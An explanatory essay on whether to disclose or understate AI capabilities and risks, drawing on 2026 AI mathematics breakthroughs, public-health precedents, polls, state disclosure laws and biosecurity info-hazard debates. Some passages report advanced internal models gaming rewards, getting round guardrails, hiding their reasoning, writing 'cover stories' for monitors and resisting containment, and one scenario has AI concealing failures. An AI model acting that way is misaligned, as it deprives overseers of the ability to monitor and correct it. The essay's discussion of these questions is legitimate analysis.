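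The secrecy also annoyed people. Meta complained in its paper on OPT-175B that restricted access was holding back research on the models' flaws, and an international group called BigScience gave a similar reason for building and releasing its model BLOOM. EleutherAI had to assemble its own training data, which it published, and Meta then used part of it. Some of the secrecy therefore led other people to build the missing pieces and give them away. Even so, models comparable to GPT-3 took about two years to become openly available, mainly because training one required so much computing power and expertise.

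None of this shows what would have happened if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 itself secret. By announcing it, OpenAI had already told everyone that a model of that size was worth building.

### The Navier–Stokes rumor

The rumors behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort grew out of a private project. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year using AI models from several companies to study whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They kept the result private while they made the ugly AI-written proof readable.

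On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, and they started work the same day. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they gave a new internal model all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. About 100 AI agents solved a version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its agents to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, and about 10,000 agents solved that problem on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

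The rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was wrong, as OpenAI discovered when it contacted them on September 6 to offer a joint announcement. Their silence had let the rumor grow beyond their actual work, and OpenAI then solved a Millennium problem itself.

Sam Altman said afterward, "We were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. At a news conference, they said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

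OpenAI also attributed the effort to its new model's recent big jump in mathematics. The company would probably have tried these problems before long, so the rumor may have sped up the attempt by only weeks or months. Still, OpenAI learned from the rumor only that someone had apparently succeeded, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. The mathematician Terence Tao concluded that even a rumor can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original researchers have finished, and he feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas.

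Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't announced anything, but word got out and forced them to publish in a hurry, so more secrecy might not have helped them. They released their results just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that one of their papers could only be described as "AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

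### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumor had reached OpenAI. Hardly anyone else was using a smooth outside force to work on these equations, and OpenAI's proof used one. He had also put all his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He said he wasn't accusing anyone, but that he had asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts and got no answer.

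OpenAI replied that nobody there, human or AI, had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it came out. It said it had given different groups of agents different versions of the problem, including those that allow an outside force. Its Euler result also differed from theirs because it needed no outside force. OpenAI credited the pair with being first to the forced Euler result and said it would not claim the prize money.

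In the other dispute, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, wanted Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster also said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". He denied trying to take away Alpöge's credit but apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

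Both teams relied heavily on a basic strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had published over several years. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution closely followed ideas from them and their colleague Fan Zheng. If so, OpenAI's agents got most of the method from the open literature, and the rumor gave OpenAI a reason to use it.

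OpenAI's statements about Buckmaster's drafts also show that candor can be awkward. The company first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Many news stories repeated the admission. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts over the past two months to have influenced the system. OpenAI may have checked in the meantime, but people who already distrusted the company now had two different answers to compare.

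### Mad cow disease

The standard example of reassurance gone wrong is BSE, or mad cow disease, which British vets identified in late 1986. For almost a decade the government told people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that ten young people had a new form of a fatal brain disease and that BSE was the most likely cause. The brain disease has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

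In 2000, a public inquiry under Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed that the risk to people was remote. But they were terrified of causing an irrational scare, and the inquiry concluded that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". A scientific working party had called the risk remote in 1989 but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that assessment was wrong. Officials kept repeating that the risk was remote and forgot the warning.

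Ministers therefore described the danger as they saw it, but they left out how unsure the scientists were. The inquiry found that this omission also made the precautions less effective, because nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people enforcing the rules in slaughterhouses. Silence also made it harder to find out how far BSE had spread, because in the first half of 1987 the state veterinary service stopped its staff from making information about the disease public.

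The inquiry said the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that confidence in what the government said about risk had also suffered. This loss of confidence is surprisingly hard to see in general measures of trust. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who trusted governments to put the country before their party at least most of the time fell from 33 percent in 1991 to 24 percent in 1994 and 22 percent in 1996. Most of the fall came before the announcement. People may have stopped believing officials about food without changing their minds about government as a whole, which would still be a problem when officials need to talk to them about food.

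### Masks

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said that masks did not effectively protect the general public from the coronavirus but that health workers needed them, two claims in obvious tension. On April 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending cloth face coverings for everyone. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had also advised against masks in March. In June, he explained that officials had been worried about a shortage.

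Some of the early advice was an honest mistake, since experts had underestimated how much people spread the virus before they felt ill. But the shortage was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, and officials could have given that reason alone.

Politics probably explains more of the later collapse of trust in health officials than this episode does, though critics often blame the episode. In polls by KFF, a health research organization, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about the virus fell from 83 percent in April 2020 to 67 percent in September. The April poll took place after the advice on masks had changed, so trust was still very high after the reversal was public. Over the same months, trust in Fauci fell from 77 to 48 percent among Republicans and rose from 80 to 86 percent among Democrats. If the mask advice had been the main cause, trust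 should have fallen in both parties. The reversal did give Fauci's opponents a true story to tell, and they were still telling it years later.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost credibility?

Officials often give false reassurance because they fear that admitting doubt will make people stop listening. Experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. The drop came mostly when the text expressed the uncertainty in words, and a numerical range reduced trust little.

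Saying that a risk from AI is "between 5 and 20 percent" may reduce trust less than saying that nobody really knows. Admitting that experts disagree, as AI experts often do, is riskier. In a 2020 review of earlier studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges had neutral or positive effects, while reports of experts contradicting each other tended to have negative ones.

Those studies mostly measured what people thought before anyone turned out to be wrong. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) looked at what happens afterward, in five survey experiments about COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasizing the uncertainty in projections sometimes reduced trust in science, and downplaying it could raise support in the short term. But when a projection was later reversed, the gain shrank or turned into a loss. Sounding sure is riskiest for speakers who expect to be proved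 wrong soon, and AI forecasts have been going out of date very quickly.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Clear descriptions of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague, reassuring descriptions lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine.

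Petersen's result is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. Candor made people less likely to do what the authorities wanted. Someone who fears that a frank description of AI will start a race could argue that trust is little help if the race starts anyway. But vagueness, which cautious people usually choose, lowered trust and brought no benefit.

### Which kind of understatement survives discovery

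False reassurance backfires worst when people find out, because they can compare the statement with the facts. If an AI company denied having a dangerous model and a leak proved otherwise, hardly anyone would believe its next denial, even if it was true and the government badly needed to rely on it.

Misleading people with true statements is not much safer than lying. Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) found that negotiators who did this thought it more ethical than lying, but the people they misled judged them about as harshly as liars. Readers might react the same way to a safety report that mentions only the mild findings.

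When people notice it, silence usually causes the least resentment. Few people resented the physicists of 1940 for holding back their papers, since they had promised nobody an account of their work and had an obvious reason to keep quiet. People react much worse to silence when someone has asked a direct question. In experiments by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton (2016), people preferred a possible date who gave the worst available answer on a questionnaire over one who declined to answer.

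If a company discusses its unreleased models only when they are harmless, rivals can infer from its silence when to worry. A company that says in advance that it will never discuss them reveals much less, and nobody can later accuse it of pretending. MIRI's announcement that it would withhold its research by default had this advantage, but MIRI had no products to sell. A company that needs customers and investors will find it hard to stay quiet about good news.

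## What the public and policymakers lose when they are underinformed

Understatement can do harm even if nobody notices it, because people who don't know what AI systems can do make worse decisions about them. Paul Christiano, who was then running the Alignment Research Center, argued this in detail in the summer of 2023. One of the center's teams, later the independent organization METR, tested language models for dangerous abilities and had to decide how much to publish. Many people who worried about AI wanted it to publish little.

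Christiano wanted the team to share its test tasks, the results for particular models, and descriptions of what the models did well and badly. He was thinking mainly of agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. He was also willing to reveal small improvements in how to build agents if these were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this would draw more money into AI.

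### Who needs to know

Christiano thought AI developers themselves would be more careful if they had better information. A company deciding how well to guard a model has to estimate how much harm a thief could do with it, and if the estimate is too low, the company will spend too little on security. Even a cautious company can underestimate its model. For example, it might trust test results because it wrongly believes the model can't tell a test from the real world.

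He also expected governments to react mainly to dangerous abilities they knew about. He thought information about capabilities would influence policy more than it influenced investment, unless a disaster came first, such as an AI taking over a data center. That information would also make reckless policies harder to defend in public.

He thinks the same information wouldn't speed up AI very much, because the people building language models already had a good feel for what the models could do. Published results mostly inform everyone else. The people who wanted to scale up AI were also pushing so hard that they were already running short of chips and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. And useful ideas tend to occur to several people at once. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several users had independently discovered that it could reason better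 by writing out its steps.

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's training code, and the best guess is that this delayed Meta by only two weeks, which fits this argument. The argument is weaker for unreleased work, which even experts may not know about, as OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumor showed.

One commenter warned that companies might compete for the top score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The testing team had done something similar in its first report, which gave only the number of agents that completed each task. Lawmakers could still learn what AI can do from such a report, but no company could use it in an advertisement.

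### How large the benefits might be

Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". He also made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harm from accelerating AI development, though nobody has measured either quantity.

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and better understanding removes a fifth of this risk, or 2 percentage points. By his ratio, acceleration would add back 0.2 to 0.4 points, so sharing would still be clearly worthwhile. But his ratio is a wild guess and could plausibly be off by a factor of five. If understanding removed only a twenty-fifth of the risk, or 0.4 points, acceleration could cancel the whole benefit.

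Christiano had also helped start the testing project, so he had a reason to think its results were worth publishing. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his arguments pointed the same way, but said he had backed the project because he already believed them.

Other specialists mostly agreed with him. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do, and in 2023 she asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether this would be good or bad. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. When asked for their first instinct, 11 of the 30 said they were torn.

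The survey has weaknesses. It wasn't anonymous, Cotra chose whom to ask, and she worked for a foundation with much influence over the field's funding. She was also married to Christiano, as she disclosed. Some people may have hesitated to object, but the result is lopsided enough to suggest that few specialists firmly opposed this kind of research.

### Trading a day now for half a day later

Christiano's least intuitive argument is that speeding up AI progress now slows it later. Publishing a result can attract investment, which speeds up progress but uses up some of the easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023, by improving agents, would slow later progress by half a day. Powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner, but people would have one day less with weak AI and half a day more with strong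 AI.

He thought the later time was more valuable, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, the gain and the loss cancel out:

net effect = (payback × value of a later day) − 1 = (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0

The payback is the share of a day that comes back later. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9, and he thought a later day might often be worth much more than two days now. The table shows the net effect, in present days, for different paybacks and different values of a later day.

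| Payback | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth twice as much as an earlier one, the effect of acceleration could range from losing a full day to gaining most of one. Christiano thought that more investment in AI was probably harmful overall, but much less harmful than people feared.

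Slower progress later can't largely offset every kind of faster progress now. If all progress happened a day sooner, everything would arrive a day sooner, with no later slowdown. Christiano thought that faster software improvements were partly offset by slower progress later, while more and better chips sped up later progress too. On his account, an announcement that persuades companies to build chip factories is therefore worse than one that persuades them to write better software.

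Some people think progress in general builds momentum, which would make the payback negative. If it were −0.5 and a later day were worth two, speeding up by a day would lose the equivalent of two days. AI that does research makes this more plausible. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes AI as already speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. Christiano had considered such a loop and thought it made later days both more valuable and harder to win back. If a later day were worth four instead of two, and the payback fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the net effect would still be zero.

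The argument also gets weaker over time. Christiano was comparing 2023 with a future in which AI would be very powerful, and by late 2026 much of that future had arrived. Speeding up progress by a day now loses one of the valuable days and leaves less time to gain anything in return. But by the same reasoning, each day that governments don't know what AI can do also does more harm than it did in 2023.

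### How his expectations about agents turned out

Christiano was especially relaxed about speeding up the development of agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. Early agents such as AutoGPT pursued a goal by taking steps a person would approve of, and wrote out their reasoning in plain language for people to check.

He was right that agents would soon matter. In 2023 they barely worked, and three years later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He was also right that models that reason at length and use tools would pull further ahead of models that answer at once.

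His expectations about safety have held up much less well. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing what their developers wanted. He also doubted that training agents by trial and error on whole tasks would add much to their abilities. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that trial-and-error training is one of the main causes of rapid progress. More capable systems are also better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

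Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted much of this in 2023 in reply to Christiano. He expected companies to train agents directly on complicated tasks and the agents' written reasoning to become a less faithful guide to what they were doing. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano's mistake about agents removes one reason not to worry about accelerating them, but it doesn't undermine his main argument for publishing. It may even strengthen that argument, because a developer who still believed in 2026 what Christiano believed in 2023 would be trusting its agents far too much.

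### Whether anyone would act on the information

Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time of its secrecy policy, was one of the four people who told Cotra they had no idea whether her project was good. He wrote that he didn't think "we have any workable plan" for reacting when dangerous capabilities arrive. He expected developers would then either train their systems until the warning signs disappeared and carry on, or realize they were in deep trouble and slow way down. He thought slowing down was the only good option, so he wanted hard limits on AI immediately, without waiting for measurements. He also feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security.

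Soares accepted that any good strategy probably requires knowing what AI can do, so he wasn't arguing for understatement. But if he is right, the benefits of sharing that knowledge are smaller than they look. Suppose the benefits are five times the harm from acceleration if people respond sensibly, and zero if they don't. Then publishing is worthwhile only if people have more than a one in five chance of responding sensibly.

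Events in 2026 partly support Soares. Mills reports that researchers haven't found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. So three years after Soares complained that there was no agreed plan, the people who knew the most about the danger still didn't have one. But knowledge of the danger has had some effect. The heads of the leading companies have called for slower development, and OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay its releases.

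People who favor understatement also worry that well-informed officials will decide to race. President Trump is the most important example. When reporters asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win, and he put its lead over China at about a year.

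Trump seems to believe that AI is powerful but not that it might escape control, which is the combination of beliefs most likely to lead to a race. Warnings about the danger are hard to blame for this, since he rejected them. If worried researchers stopped speaking up, officials would hear mostly from companies with a reason to make winning sound attractive.

### What insiders knew in November 2026

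Mills's story, published on November 24, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some of those who know the models best fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

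One researcher told Mills that if AI systems become smarter than people, they will be able to trick people, and many existing safety methods will then stop working. The models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but recent breakthroughs have shocked the researchers who made them.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson gave the example of delays to training a recent model to allow more security work.

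Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. Two dozen is still a lot of sources for a story like this, and neither company disputed the account in the statements Mills quotes. But outsiders can't tell from the story which tests went wrong, how often, or how many people "many employees" means at companies that employ thousands.

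The existence of these models was public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than 150 years. Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had publicly quoted Amodei's warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

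The public heard about the mathematics in detail and got general warnings about safety, but much of the detail about failures of control came from anonymous employees. People who fear a race would want nearly the opposite, since the impressive capability claims that were made public might spur on rivals, while the specific danger claims that stayed mostly private might persuade everyone to slow down. Companies also limit what outside evaluators can publish. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a November assessment of how fast its research was accelerating.

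### How far officials are from developers

US President Donald Trump expressed no concerns at all in his remark about extinction from AI. That same week, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a figure of 10 percent was "not unreasonable".

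Croxton reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, but he said this before most of the breakthroughs of 2026.

Some officials are less relaxed. According to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early October that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents. He was also impatient with the companies and said they must take responsibility for the risks they create. His complaint about alarm without solutions resembles Soares's complaint about the lack of a plan, but Bessent wants the companies to supply the solutions, while Soares wants governments to stop the companies.

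The Commerce Department's AI testing center has "Super Intelligence" in its name. This suggests that American officials disagree with developers much more about how dangerous advanced AI is than about whether it is coming. Understating AI's capabilities would therefore do little to calm the government now, and understating the danger would leave the government's biggest misunderstanding in place.

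Public statements don't always reflect what officials believe. A president may play down a danger to avoid frightening people or to strengthen his negotiating position before a summit, and Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. The employees who speak out are also not a random sample of AI researchers. Still, the gap between "more than 10 percent" and no concern is too large to dismiss as tact.

### What the public believes

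Ordinary Americans' views are closer to those of the worried employees than to those of their president. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll survey, found that 38 percent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

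In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults the same month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it was too fast, but 54 percent of Republicans agreed. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

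Poll results on unfamiliar topics can depend heavily on wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five, although the wording did affect the results. When Pew offered a neutral answer, 37 percent chose it. In the same survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew asked a slightly different version of the question.

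People can worry about AI and want it to slow down without knowing what it can do, who is building it or which safeguards have failed. On November 21, 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would ever solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. By then, AI had already solved at least two of the most famous such problems. Pew found that many Americans also wrongly think China is ahead in AI.

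The public has already heard general warnings about AI, so toning them down now won't keep the idea of dangerous AI from spreading. Voters lack the detail that would help them judge a particular rule. In a Quinnipiac poll, for example, 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. That support gives politicians a reason to pass some kind of standard, but hardly anyone outside the companies knows enough about the most advanced models to say what it should require.

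The source of the information also matters. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. Many people would discount even an honest statement from a company or the White House, and they would become more distrustful if they learned that they had been falsely reassured. Information from independent testers may therefore be more useful to the public.

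### Building AGI in secret

Some people fear that AI companies will keep AGI secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, made this argument in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where he used AGI to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He estimated that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear that the public would turn against them, competitors would speed up and the government might shut them down.

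Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would most likely end up with superhuman AI that only appeared to share the group's goals. A single serious failure could lead to this outcome if the AI tried to hide the failure. If the AI did obey the group, a tiny number of people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

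Kokotajlo once believed that openness was bad because it would cause a race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public didn't. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than American lawmakers did.

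He didn't want companies to publish everything. Under his proposal, a company whose AI passed certain test scores would have to do the following:

- Post its best internal results on every important capability.
- Let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models it was using internally, under heavy monitoring.
- Publish an argument for why it wasn't endangering the public, and let its own employees criticize that argument openly.

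Kokotajlo thought this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking for problems. Terrorists still couldn't get the models themselves.

One commenter objected that these measures would reveal a lot to competitors. They would show which lines of research worked and help other companies raise money. American companies also probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn more from a public announcement than China would. And if only careful companies published, reckless ones would get their information.

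Another commenter replied that people should judge the proposal as a rule for every company, so reckless companies would have to publish too. This commenter also suspected that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was going on, while the public could dismiss it as hype because no credible source had confirmed it. The two commenters mainly disagreed about how much publication would speed up competitors, and neither had an estimate.

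By late 2026, some of Kokotajlo's predictions looked accurate. Companies had much stronger models than they had released, and some staff wanted to keep such models internal permanently. In November the Associated Press learned that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). An arrangement like this could let a small part of the executive branch decide who else hears about a dangerous model. But employees have proved more willing to talk than Kokotajlo feared, and companies that want to impress customers and mathematicians have trouble keeping a breakthrough secret.

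### What state laws require

Three states have made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore break California law by falsely denying that a model is dangerous, though often not by staying silent about the danger.

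New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state does.

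These laws would help with some of the problems that Christiano described. Published frameworks make it easier to see whether a company is taking too few precautions, and an auditor can check whether it follows its own rules. But the laws deal mostly with safety procedures and accidents, and much less with what models can do. A company could obey all of them without posting the internal test results that Kokotajlo wanted.

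Disclosure requirements are weakest for models that companies never release. California requires a public report on a new model when the developer makes it available to others. For models used internally, large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which the public can't see. If Anthropic and OpenAI decide that their best models are too dangerous to release, California's officials may learn something about the danger, but voters will still depend on employees who talk to reporters to find out about it.

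## Telling some things to some people in biology and AI

A company with an alarming result can give the details to people who can do something about the danger, and give everyone else a shorter but accurate account. This selective disclosure is meant to help defenders more than attackers or rivals. For example, California officials receive risk summaries that voters don't. Selective disclosure isn't understatement as long as the short account gives people roughly the right idea of how serious the danger is.

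Biologists have argued about how to do this for much longer than AI researchers have. Lewis and colleagues examined three of their disputes.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. They had added a gene to the virus, and the altered version killed vaccinated mice. The fear was that somebody would do the same to smallpox.

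The researchers published everything. The Australian government decided publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could do. Critics thought information about altering smallpox, which kills about 30 percent of the people it infects, could only be dangerous. A different group at the researchers' institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have done the experiment.

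Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on smallpox drugs. There is no public sign that anyone has misused it, but that is only mildly reassuring, since hardly anyone could get hold of smallpox to alter. Lewis and colleagues think publication was harder to justify here than in the toxin case below, because the worst outcome would threaten civilization and the paper gave a capable attacker a large part of what they would need.

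### Bird flu

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. H5N1 doesn't spread easily between people, but by 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections.

That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that journals print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials hoped to send the full papers to scientists and health agencies with a good reason to see them. This would have been a nearly pure case of selective disclosure, but it never happened. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing in full. In March the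 board reviewed revised versions and this time supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June.

The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could send his paper to the journal. Flu researchers stopped this kind of work for about a year, and the American government began vetting proposed experiments before funding them.

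Supporters of publishing argued that the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not all in one strain, so health officials could watch for them. Opponents argued that the genetic sequence would save an attacker a lot of work. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a choice between two enemies, because secrecy makes natural bird flu harder to fight, while openness helps terrorists.

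The compromise also came too late. Fouchier had already described his results in public, and the dispute then revealed to everyone which experiments the experts feared most.

### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, researchers in California reported finding an eighth type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They said existing antitoxins did not work against it, and they asked the journal to let them publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed because no treatment existed.

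The decision looks responsible, and the researchers may well have meant it that way, but it also limited how many other laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. Other laboratories eventually got strains of the bacterium and reported in 2016 that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

So the alarming claim was largely wrong, and secrecy helped it last because the people most able to correct it couldn't see the data. In the meantime, anyone planning a response had to prepare for an untreatable poison, and any attacker who read the papers learned that one supposedly existed. In this case, withholding the details exaggerated the danger, whereas people usually expect secrecy to downplay it.

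In a commentary on the reassessment, Paul Keim accepted that scientists should limit misuse but wrote that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". A laboratory that keeps the sequence of a new toxin private has an advantage in studying it, whatever its reasons for doing so.

Crawford and colleagues give an example of how valuable early outside criticism can be. In the early 1970s, a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, pointed out to her supervisor that this was an animal tumor virus and that the bacteria live in the human gut. The laboratory had not fully thought about the danger until then.

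### Three principles

From these disputes, Lewis and colleagues drew three principles:

1. Anticipate which work might produce hazardous information before anyone does it.
2. Work out how, and how much, the information would help both good and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

The first principle would have helped most with bird flu, since a funder can refuse or redesign an experiment much more easily than a journal can suppress its results. But it can't prevent every problem, because information may become dangerous later, as the smallpox genome did once laboratories could make long pieces of DNA to order.

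For the second principle, Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. They would have leaned toward disclosing the toxin sequence, at least to some people, because even governments have failed to spread a toxin widely enough to kill huge numbers. They recommend caution when nobody knows how bad a hazard is, but they also say that information that would settle the question is very valuable, and the sequence was information of that kind.

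The third principle allows many options between secrecy and full publication. Scientists can check who is asking for the data, or publish the result without pointing out how to misuse it. Crawford and colleagues add that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit.

Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, tried to estimate the harm from telling everyone. They imagine a new weapon design that accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over 30 years, and that other people will discover and discuss in ten years anyway. Publicizing it today means 30 years of exposure instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. This adds 2.5 percent of the original total risk, not 2.5 percentage points as they write. If the total was 10 percent, publicity would raise it to 10.25 percent, which could still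 be far too much added risk to justify a blog post.

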